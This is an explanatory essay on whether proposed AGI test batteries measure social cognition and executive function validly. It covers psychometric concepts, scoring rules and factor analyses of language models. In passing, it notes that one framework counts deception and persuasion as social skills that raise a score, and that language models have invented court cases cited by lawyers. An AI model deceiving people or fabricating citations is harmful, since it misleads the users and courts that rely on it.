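# Do general-intelligence benchmarks with social and executive-function tests measure the right things, and what would they say about people who score poorly?

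## What the benchmarks test and how they are scored

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with cognitive abilities about as broad and strong as a human's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, one of its co-authors, who coined it independently in 2001. Researchers still disagree about which human to use as the comparison and how strong the abilities must be. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a survey of proposed tests by the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, reports that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

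Two recent proposals try to fill the gap by borrowing from psychology. Both would give machines something like the batteries psychologists have long given people, which are sets of tests that each measure a different ability. In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues published *A Definition of AGI*, which sets out a battery that produces a single percentage score. Dan Hendrycks is at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and his 32 co-authors come from universities, companies and other institutes. Burnell and Legg's group at Google DeepMind published its framework in March 2026. Both proposals include tests of social cognition (interpreting social information and responding appropriately) and executive function (the abilities that regulate goal-directed behaviour, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching between tasks).

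Some of the tests are quite simple. In the 2025 battery, a machine has to sort cards by a rule it hasn't been told, and say whether a shopper in a two-sentence story knows that the crisps in the can she has picked up are mouldy. Most adults can do both kinds of task, but some fail both, so it is unclear what we can conclude about a machine that passes or a person who fails.

### Some terms from psychological testing

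A test score is indirect evidence of a construct, which is psychologists' term for the ability a test is supposed to measure. Inhibition is one construct, and theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and reason from them) is another. Physical fitness is an everyday example. Gym teachers can't measure it directly, so they time a run and infer fitness from the result.

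Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct. A written quiz on road signs has good construct validity as a measure of whether someone knows the signs, but very little as a measure of whether they can drive. Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation of the score rather than to the test itself, and this matters a good deal when the test-taker is a machine instead of a person.

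Reliability is how consistently a test ranks the same test-takers when they take it again. If a kitchen scale shows the flour as heavier than the sugar at breakfast but lighter at lunch, and nobody has touched either bag, the scale is unreliable. A highly reliable test can still be invalid. The road-sign quiz might rank the same learners in the same order every week and still give an examiner no information about how well they park.

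The norming sample is the group of people whose scores define what counts as average, low or high. A boy at the 30th percentile for height, for example, is taller than 30% of the children measured for the growth chart. At the same height, he would be at a lower percentile on a chart based on a taller population.

Task impurity means that a test of one ability also draws on others, so a low score can have several causes. A child who gets an arithmetic word problem wrong may be bad at sums or may have misread the question.

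### The Google DeepMind framework

Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that require a system to combine several building blocks. The taxonomy covers what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it does so, so a language model that planned in a way no brain does would still count as planning.

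Under executive functions the taxonomy has six abilities:

- Goal setting and maintenance: adopting an aim and keeping hold of it, so that it organises action.
- Planning: working out a sequence of future steps toward the aim.
- Inhibitory control: suppressing a learned or habitual response in favour of one that suits the goal, as a driver does on first crossing into a country that drives on the other side.
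- Cognitive flexibility: switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking.
- Conflict resolution: choosing an action in the face of contradictory goals or competing responses. It has nothing to do with settling quarrels between people.
- Working memory: manipulating information internally for the sake of a goal, for instance keeping track of the intermediate sums in a calculation.

Some of this depends on how abilities are classified. Attentional control, the ability to focus on what is relevant and ignore the rest, appears under attention, though psychologists often count it as an executive function. One part of metacognition could also be classified as an executive function.

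The taxonomy divides social cognition into three parts. Social perception is reading cues such as facial expressions, tone of voice and body language. Theory of mind is reasoning about other people's beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and perspectives. Social skills are recognising and acting on social norms and expectations, and Burnell and colleagues list cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion among them. They note that deception and persuasion could count as harmful capabilities, depending on the context, but they include both, so being better at deception would raise a social cognition score, other things being equal.

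Measurement runs in three stages. In the first, evaluators give the system a broad suite of tasks that covers every faculty. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible, to limit task impurity. The tasks should stay private, because a system's answers are weak evidence of general intelligence if it has already seen the questions or their solutions. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. The suite should include both tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines and tasks at the limits of human ability. It should also vary the format, since quirks of format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines.

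Next, a large sample of people, called the norming sample, does the same tasks with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. They reason that real-world situations call for abilities that people develop by adulthood and hone in school. Adults who left school earlier would not be in the comparison group.

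In the last stage, evaluators calculate what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties, and plot the percentages side by side as a profile. Burnell and colleagues describe three example profiles. A system below the sample's median on one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample on every faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further scrutiny before concluding much, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

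They do not add the ten numbers together or name a percentile at which a system becomes AGI. But they hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This is close to what testers call a conjunctive threshold, a rule that requires the test-taker to reach the mark on every ability, so that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another.

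A good deal remains open. To place a system on the human distribution, evaluators need one score per faculty for every person and every machine. They could get it by pooling the results of the separate tasks or by fitting an item-response model, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Either way Burnell and colleagues want an estimate of the uncertainty attached to each score, and two of the sources of uncertainty that they name are the problems defined above. One is construct validity: a set of tasks may fail to isolate the faculty in its title. Another is the randomness of generative systems, which can give wildly different results when they repeat the same task, so that a single run may have poor reliability. (The remaining source is the quality of the tasks and prompts.)

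The framework applies to whole systems, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how a system works inside and its parts may not be separable. But tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, its score reflects how well it searches rather than what it remembers, and a reader could not tell this from the score alone. Burnell and colleagues leave decisions about tools to the designers of each test and ask, as a minimum, that the human sample have the same tools.

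So far the battery is mostly a plan, and the profiles in the paper belong to hypothetical systems. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the paper in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, they invited outside researchers to write the missing tests in a competition with $200,000 in prizes. They asked for tests of the five faculties where good evaluations were scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

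### The 2025 definition and its percentage score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as versatile (broad) and proficient (deep) as those of a well-educated adult. They decide which abilities to include using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll.

The theory grew out of factor analysis, in which researchers give many people many different tests and look at which scores rise and fall together. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on another, and they also tend, less strongly, to do well at mentally rotating shapes. The theory accounts for such patterns with a hierarchy. General intelligence is at the top, and below it are broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving novel problems) and visual processing. Each broad ability includes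 several narrow ones, such as induction or spatial scanning. From the late 1990s onward, publishers based their revisions of almost all the major clinical intelligence tests on this theory, explicitly or implicitly.

The theory describes differences among people, and its makers did not have machines in mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of rival AGI definitions, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) 

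keeps these two things apart: the theory's independent origin, and the later choices about how to adapt the tests to AI, how to weight them and how to certify a result. Those later choices are the work of Hendrycks and colleagues.

"A Definition of AGI" divides general intelligence into ten domains. Three of them concern memory: working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. Visual processing and auditory processing cover the senses, and the other five are mathematics, speed, on-the-spot reasoning, general knowledge, and reading and writing. Each domain counts for 10% of the total, to favour breadth. Within each domain, narrower abilities are worth a few percentage points each, which a system earns by reaching a set threshold. The total is called the "AGI Score", and 100% signifies AGI.

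The rule is compensatory below 100%, since points from mathematics are worth as much as points from memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90% with a zero for long-term memory storage and would then have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. At 100% the rule becomes conjunctive, because a system can't miss any points. Some domains still don't require proficiency in everything they cover. Full marks for science, for instance, require proficiency in only two of physics, chemistry and biology.

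The marks are set against different standards rather than a single norming sample. In science and history, a system needs the top grade on Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of high school. That grade often corresponds to roughly the 80th percentile or better among those who take the exam. Induction is scored by percentile on Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker finds the rule behind a grid of shapes. A system gets no points below the human median, one point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two points at the 90th percentile or above. It takes the puzzles once in words and once as pictures, for a maximum of four points. Elsewhere, the mark is a fixed accuracy on an existing AI benchmark.

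The "well-educated adult" is therefore a composite. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested areas, not someone with a college degree. They also acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral.

### Where the social and executive items sit

Most of the explicitly social and executive items fall under on-the-spot reasoning. Theory of mind counts for 2% of the total, planning for 1%, and card sorting (called "adaptation") for 1%.

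To earn the theory-of-mind points, a system has to reach human-level accuracy on both FANToM and ToMBench, two benchmarks built for language models. The story of the mouldy crisps is the sample item. A typical planning problem is to fit a fourteen-day trip to London, Bucharest and Reykjavik around the available direct flights and the dates when a friend will be in Bucharest. A second planning benchmark consists of block-stacking puzzles.

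The card-sorting item is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which comes from clinical psychology. The cards differ in the colour, shape and number of the figures on them. The test-taker places each card, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to work out the sorting rule from that. Then the rule changes without warning, and the test-taker has to notice, drop the old rule and look for the new one.

Two other tasks that psychologists often use to study executive function appear in other domains. Dual n-back is under working memory. The test-taker follows a stream of images and a stream of sounds at once, and reports whenever the current item in either stream matches the one two steps earlier. The Stroop task is under long-term memory retrieval, as a test of how fast someone can name things. People name the ink colour of a word that spells out a different colour, and the Stroop effect is the extra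 time they take because of the mismatch.

| Item | Domain | Weight | Mark | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | On-the-spot reasoning | 2% | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench | 2% |
| Planning | On-the-spot reasoning | 1% | 90% on Natural Plan and 90% on PlanBench's block puzzles | 1% |
| Card sorting | On-the-spot reasoning | 1% | Fewer than 15 errors in total | 0% |
| Dual n-back | Working memory | 1% | 85% at two steps back | No separate figure |
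| Naming, including Stroop | Long-term memory retrieval | 1% | Stroop effect under 90 milliseconds | No separate figure |

A system must reach the marks for theory of mind and planning to earn the points for them, but an evaluator could still withhold the points from a system that does. Reaching the card-sorting or n-back mark is enough to earn the points for that test, provided that the system has not memorised the test and can handle variations on it.

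Social ability also affects the score through tests of other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues place cognitive empathy under common-sense knowledge and the recognition of facial emotion under image captioning, and one of their sample items for speed is to quickly pick out the angriest of several voices. Cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion have no items of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that theory-of-mind questions draw on general knowledge as well as reasoning, which is an example of task impurity.

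The two proposals therefore give these abilities very different prominence. In the 2025 definition, theory of mind, planning and card sorting together make up 4% of a single total score. In the DeepMind framework, social cognition and executive functions are two of the ten faculties, each shown separately in the profile, so a poor result stays visible however well the system does elsewhere. The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as an executive function. Burnell and colleagues include working memory, and counting the 2025 definition's whole working-memory domain would raise the share from 4% to 14%. That overstates the share, because the domain also awards points for plain recall and for answering questions about a long film.

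### The scores so far

Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) a score of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) a score of 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage. On the social and executive items, GPT-4 scored zero for theory of mind, planning and card sorting. GPT-5 earned full marks for theory of mind and planning but also scored zero for card sorting.

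These figures are out of date, but in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still showed only the same two scores. The definition consists of task descriptions that anyone can apply by hand, so outsiders could score a newer model, though two graders might disagree. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive declared that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society found that neither he nor OpenAI's president, who had said much the same, had specified a definition or a test, and that Astra had not been directly evaluated on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

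Indirect evidence suggests that GPT-5's zero for card sorting does not reflect what the best current systems can do. Hendrycks and colleagues describe that item as related to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments where the player must discover the goals and rules without instructions. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. However, ARC-AGI-3 is a different test, and its results do not convert into points on the AGI Score.

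In a comment on *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, estimates a 50% chance that a system will have an AGI Score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Theory of mind, planning and card sorting are together worth 4% of the score, so a system could reach 95% while failing all three.

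## The case for human abilities as the yardstick

A definition of AGI needs a standard of comparison, and Hendrycks and colleagues choose people because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has also generated billions and isn't generally intelligent. They also see a problem with lists of hard tasks, because people change the criteria each time a specialised system masters a task that seemed to require human intellect. The abilities of an educated adult change much more slowly than those criteria.

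Psychologists have also spent more than a century working out what those abilities are. Burnell and colleagues draw on evidence from factor analysis, experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. If an injury takes away one ability and leaves another intact, the two are probably distinct. In a 1980 study they cite, for example, people with amnesia learned and retained a pattern-analysing skill despite their trouble remembering new facts. Evaluators who use this research start with a list of abilities supported by independent evidence, though Burnell and colleagues say that many debates about human cognition remain unsettled.

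### Weak components and workarounds

A system that gets half the questions right on a mixed exam might be mediocre at everything, or excellent at half the subjects and hopeless at the rest. Unlike a single score, a profile distinguishes the two cases. In an example Khoja and Hiscott give from 2025, top models did worse than most people on Raven's matrices shown as pictures. With written descriptions of the same puzzles, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. Khoja and Hiscott infer that the models had trouble with perception rather than reasoning. This is plausible but not certain, because whoever writes the description has already solved part of the puzzle by picking out the features that matter.

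Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that weaknesses matter more than an average suggests. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its power. On this view, GPT-5's full marks in mathematics can't make up for its zero in long-term memory storage, because someone has to explain the job to it again in every session. Khoja and Hiscott are a little more cautious, and say that a system is "arguably" only as strong as its weakest link.

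How far this holds depends on the task. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use a formula that makes the choice explicit. They take a system's level on each ability (θ), weight it by the ability's importance to a job (w), and combine the results into a suitability score (S):

S = (w₁θ₁ᵖ + w₂θ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

The weights add up to 1, and p controls how much one ability can compensate for another. Suppose a job draws equally on two abilities, and one system has levels of 9 and 1 while another has 4 and 4.

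| Setting | Lopsided system (9 and 1) | Balanced system (4 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1: ordinary average | 5 | 4 |
| p = 0: geometric mean | 3 | 4 |
| p approaching minus infinity: only the lowest level counts | 1 | 4 |

The bottleneck claim is that real work resembles the last row, or at least the middle one. Prunty and colleagues think that strengths can make up for weaknesses in some tasks but not in others. Someone who often forgets errands can compensate by planning carefully, but excellent spatial reasoning won't help a driver who can't carry out the movements of driving. They use the middle setting by default and describe it as an assumption, not a finding.

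Compensation can also hide a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a system uses one strength to cover a gap elsewhere. Their main example is memory. A language model can take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The models of 2025 learned nothing lasting from their conversations, so users who wanted a model to keep track of a project put the project's whole history into the context window. The model could then answer questions about last week's work by rereading the record of it, as a person with amnesia might use a diary.

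But as the diary grows, rereading it takes more computation and can overload the model's ability to pick out what matters. Hendrycks and colleagues judge that the method fails for tasks that build up context over days or weeks. An hour-long test wouldn't reveal the problem, because rereading works well for that long.

Their other example is search. A model that looks facts up makes fewer things up, but searching hides that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has no lasting memory of its dealings with a user.

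### What a system achieves, and how

Burnell and colleagues test what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so, a distinction they trace to David Marr, who studied vision. An abacus and a pocket calculator both add, though they work in different ways. If a model answers correctly, it doesn't matter to them whether it remembered the information or reread it. Because short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain, Burnell and colleagues ask instead how much information a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. Similarly, language models receive text directly, without seeing letters on a page, so they require only that a system understand a text at least as well as a person reading it would.

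This choice protects the framework from the objection that machines don't really plan or understand because they don't work like brains. Someone can believe that a language model understands nothing and still agree that it found a workable route through three cities. It also lets evaluators keep their tests when engineers change how the systems work. But it doesn't settle whether a given score indicates the same ability in a machine as in a person. That is a question of measurement invariance, which means that equally able test-takers have the same chance of getting each score regardless of group.

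Neither group follows the principle fully. Burnell and colleagues write that automatic pattern matching wouldn't typically count as reasoning, which is a rule about how a system gets its answers. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the same narrow abilities as people, and they distrust tasks that it could solve by compensating for a missing ability. Their objection to such contortions is strongest when it doesn't depend on how the system works. Rereading is a poor substitute for memory because it fails over long periods, and a month-long test could show this. If engineers built a system whose rereading worked reliably for years, Burnell and colleagues would have to credit it with memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues would lose their main reason for denying that it had one.

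### Why social and executive abilities are included

Burnell and colleagues include these abilities because they predict that a system that can't plan will struggle with long, multi-step tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will do badly in complex dealings with people.

An AI system organising a conference has to secure the venue before it sends out invitations with the address, and keep to the budget when a caterer recommends expensive dishes. If it can't plan, it might do each step competently but in the wrong order, and invite 200 people to a venue that someone else has already booked. It also has to notice if two speakers each believe they are giving the opening talk and neither knows about the other. Knowing a lot about conferences won't be enough if it can't work out what each speaker believes.

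Even a system with these abilities might not use them well. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do (its propensities), such as how it communicates and how willing it is to take risks. A high score for social cognition would be evidence that the system can work out what the two speakers believe, but not that it will break the news tactfully.

### Do the scores forecast performance on real tasks?

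Predictive validity is how well test scores forecast performance on something else, as school exams might forecast university grades. Burnell and colleagues say there are good theoretical reasons to expect each of their ten faculties to matter in real tasks, but that researchers still need to show that they do. Two studies provide some relevant evidence.

The first is about predicting which questions a model will get right. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of different abilities and kinds of knowledge, from 0 to 5 or more. For example, in one classic question, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. That question might rate 4 for social cognition and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language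 model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers gave the questions to 15 models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right. A model with an ability of 2 will probably fail a question that demands 4 on the same scale, and the mismatch explains why.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a statistical predictor for each model. Each predictor estimated the model's chance of success on a question from the question's demand ratings and how easy the answer was to guess. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The predictors averaged 0.84 on familiar kinds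 of task, 0.81 on kinds they hadn't been trained on, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar ones, so the demand ratings seem to capture something that carries over to new tasks.

This is encouraging for the general idea of matching abilities to demands, but it's weaker evidence for the batteries themselves:

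- The predictors forecast answers to other benchmark questions, not performance at work.
- Only about 300 of the questions, fewer than 2%, tested social cognition, and Zhou and colleagues advise caution about those results. They also had few tests involving interaction or adaptive decisions, where executive function would matter most.
- Some of the predictive power comes from features that aren't abilities, such as how unusual a question is and how many small problems it bundles together.
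- Six of the ratings predicted success about as well as all 19, so a good forecast may not need a full list of human faculties.

Prunty and colleagues get closer to real jobs. They used the same rating method to estimate the abilities of six Google and OpenAI models from about 19,500 benchmark questions. Some of the questions came from FANToM, which tests theory of mind, and PlanBench, which tests planning. The 2025 definition also uses both. They then surveyed 410 employees in six broad areas of work, from warehousing to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five abilities it would need most.

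Planning, language and several kinds of memory were among the abilities that received the most points for nearly every activity. Social abilities mattered mostly in interpersonal work. But social cognition was among the models' strongest abilities, and planning was among their weakest. This comparison is loose, because a level on one scale isn't necessarily equivalent to the same level on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest suitability score for all 18 activities, and its biggest advantage over the other models was in planning.

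The survey supports the view that planning matters at work. But Prunty and colleagues didn't check whether the systems with higher suitability scores did the work better, and they describe the scores as comparisons rather than probabilities of success. They also point out that the employees were describing what the work demands of a person. A model may match patterns to produce the same code that a human programmer produces by planning. The study also leaves out inhibition, because the two language models that rated the questions disagreed too much about the demands on attention and inhibitory control.

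The study also doesn't test the bottleneck claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in first place for 17 of the 18 activities across a wide range of p, presumably because it was the strongest model overall. A system that was brilliant at most things but terrible at planning would be a more informative case. To test the prediction about long tasks directly, researchers would need to take systems that differ mainly in planning and see which ones finish such tasks.

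### What the framework authors concede

Neither group offers its battery as a substitute for trying a system on real tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues say anyone deploying a system for a particular purpose must test it on that work.

Burnell and colleagues also think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter in machines, and they note that machines already have some abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They don't say which human abilities might be irrelevant, but Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed "not very insightful" for AI. If that is right, the 2025 definition gives a fifth of its points to two abilities that offer little insight into AI. Burnell and colleagues include working memory in their ten faculties but leave out speed because it depends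 partly on hardware and network connections, though they still recommend measuring it.

The weights are another judgement call. Hendrycks and colleagues give each domain an equal 10% but accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Dropping working memory and speed, and weighting the other eight domains equally, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 62.5% and leave GPT-4's almost unchanged at 27.5%. So the weights affect how much progress there seems to be from GPT-4 to GPT-5. What counts as AGI depends instead on which abilities are included and how high each mark is set, because a system needs every point to reach 100%, however the points are weighted.

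Those choices also reflect a particular language and culture, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. In their sample questions, they ask for English palindromes, the name of the US president and the goals of the American civil rights movement in the 1950s. A well-educated adult in Jakarta might miss all three. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that future researchers adapt the tests to other languages and cultures, but for now their "well-educated adult" is someone educated in English who knows the United States well.

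## The case against reading machines on a human scale

An adult in Jakarta who misses a question about the American civil rights movement may know as much history as an adult in Chicago who gets it right. Psychologists look for this kind of unfairness whenever they translate a test or give it to a new population. Going from people to language models is a much bigger change, and critics of the AGI test batteries argue that a model's score on a human test may not mean what the same score means for a person.

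### Equal ability, unequal scores

The history question violates measurement invariance. In symbols, the condition is:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

The vertical bar means "given". If the two sides are equal at every level of ability, an examiner who knows someone's ability can't predict their score any better by also knowing their group. One group can still score higher on average, as long as its members really are more able.

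Suppose a person and a language model are equally good at working out what other people believe, and each has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question about an unfamiliar story. The model's training data included close variants of 12 of the 20 stories on a test, and the model gets those 12 right 95% of the time because it recalls how such stories usually go.

| | 12 stories the model has met before | 8 new stories | Expected total |
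|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50% | 50% | 10 out of 20 |
| Model | 95% | 50% | 15.4 out of 20 |

On the 12 familiar stories, the person has a 50% chance of success and the model, with the same ability, has a 95% chance, so invariance fails. If people's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the person is at the 50th percentile and the model is at about the 91st. An evaluator who relied on the percentiles would conclude that the model understands people much better than the person does, though the example assumes that they are equally able.

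The bias can also make models look less able than they are. The picture version of Raven's matrices, for example, may have hidden how well models could reason. Keeping the questions private, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a private story can still resemble thousands of published ones.

Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers have to check for invariance indirectly. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate one method with a personality questionnaire. They assume that each answer depends on an underlying trait:

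answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

An item's loading is how strongly the answers to it reflect a trait. If the loadings differ between two groups, the item doesn't measure the trait the same way in both. One questionnaire item asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained 36% (0.60²) of the variation in answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6% of the variation, and the answers tracked neuroticism about as closely.

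This study usefully demonstrates the method but is weak evidence about the AGI batteries. It tested personality rather than ability, using a model from 2023. It also compared variation among one model's repeated answers with variation among different people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and they had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time.

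A mismatch in loadings might mean either that the question measures the trait poorly in machines or that machines don't have the trait. Sühr and colleagues compare the second case to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero wouldn't mean it was dead.

### Where the list of abilities came from

Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people, so it misses anything that everyone in the sample does equally well. Almost every sighted adult can tell a chair from a table, so a test of this would show no differences and produce no factor, even though engineers found it hard to build machines that could do it.

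It also means the factors describe which abilities go together in people. A detective can estimate a burglar's height from a footprint because taller people tend to have longer feet, but the same formula would give a badly wrong height for a kangaroo. Exams rely on similar patterns. People who pass the bar exam very rarely invent court cases by accident, so the exam doesn't need to test for it. Language models have passed the bar exam and have also invented cases. Sühr and colleagues report that a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers who had cited AI-generated cases.

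Even in people, psychologists disagree about what the factors are. Scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively with each other, and a general factor, *g*, summarises this pattern. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates the claim that *g* is a good statistical summary from the claim that it is a real capacity that causes people to do well. The evidence for the first claim is strong, because different test batteries give versions of *g* that correlate above 0.95. But the same pattern of correlations could arise without any general capacity.

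Thomson gave one such explanation in 1916. If the mind consisted of 100 small, unrelated skills, all equally important, and each test drew on a random 60 of them, any two tests would share about 36 skills. Their scores would therefore correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6, and factor analysis would find a strong general factor in a mind with no general ability. Another possibility is that abilities help each other develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier.

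Test designers also have to choose which abilities to include at the level below *g*. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, count about 16 broad abilities in the latest version of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, of which perhaps seven get most of the attention. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains. The theory is much older than the argument about AGI, but it doesn't determine what goes into the battery.

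This dispute affects Burnell and colleagues less because they also rely on experiments and studies of patients. But that evidence also comes from people. Even if a brain injury can impair one ability in a person and leave another intact, the two may not be separate in a language model.

### How the scores of models vary

Researchers can run a factor analysis on machines by treating each model as a test-taker. Ilić and Gignac did this with 591 language models and 12 tests, which they chose to represent four of the theory's broad abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. They expected four factors under a general one, but that structure failed because it implied some negative variances, which are impossible. A general factor plus one smaller factor, combining specialised knowledge with reading and writing, fitted much better. Scores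 for knowledge of ethics, health and miscellaneous subjects correlated at 0.98 or more, so a model that did well on one almost always did well on the others.

The general factor was also stronger than it usually is in people. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in humans. Ilić and Gignac suggest that this is partly because the tests were long, which makes scores more reliable, and covered a fairly narrow range of abilities. The average for the six shortest tests was 0.63, still higher than in people.

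Later studies also find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analyses 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard, and Krakauer analyses published scores from major AI developers.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
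|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Kearns | Large leaderboard sample | 19 | 72% of the variation that the tests share |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% after removing the general improvement over time |
| Typical human studies | – | – | 40–50% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different statistical methods. Estimates of the number of factors also differ. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports one general factor, plus leftover correlations that depend on the tests' subject matter, but notes that a 2023 analysis led by Burnell found three: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. None of these results looks much like the list of human abilities.

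However, the studies can't show that models lack the human structure, because they mostly tested knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning. Neither Ilić and Gignac nor Krakauer included a dedicated test of theory of mind or executive function. If ten tests all measure roughly the same thing, a factor analysis will find one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* draws this conclusion and recommends testing more basic and distinct abilities, which the AGI batteries are meant to do.

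The factor structure may also be changing. On a set of four tests, Krakauer found that the largest factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onwards. Developers began to release models that reason at length before answering in September 2024. The later group contained only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. When he added models one by one to a growing sample, the largest factor always explained more than 90% of the variation.

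Krakauer also looks for trade-offs between abilities. After he removed the general factor from five tests, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of –0.24. This is weak evidence of trade-offs, because removing a model's overall level leaves only its deviations from that level. These roughly cancel out, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests that contribute about equally, the average correlation would be about –0.25 even without trade-offs. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with coding.

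### Intelligence or achievement?

The AGI batteries use "AGI" for a level of ability that a system has to reach. A strong general factor can't show whether models have reached it, because the factor only reflects correlations between their scores. Gignac and Szodorai had proposed using the term for the positive correlations instead, because psychologists find general intelligence at every level of ability in people. By that definition, a collection of weak models could show AGI.

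Researchers also disagree about whether the scores reflect intelligence at all. Someone who has memorised a textbook may do as well in an exam as someone who can work out the answers. Ilić and Gignac use the neutral term "artificial general ability" and leave open whether models mainly show achievement, meaning learned knowledge and expertise. Krakauer reads their results as favouring achievement, which is a stronger conclusion than they draw.

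Model size also appears to account for some of the correlation between tasks. Kearns found that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When he included size in the statistical model from the start, he found two factors of similar strength instead of one dominant factor, and they explained 41% and 36% of the shared variation. Sühr and colleagues similarly warn that correlations between benchmarks may reflect little more than the amount of computation used in training.

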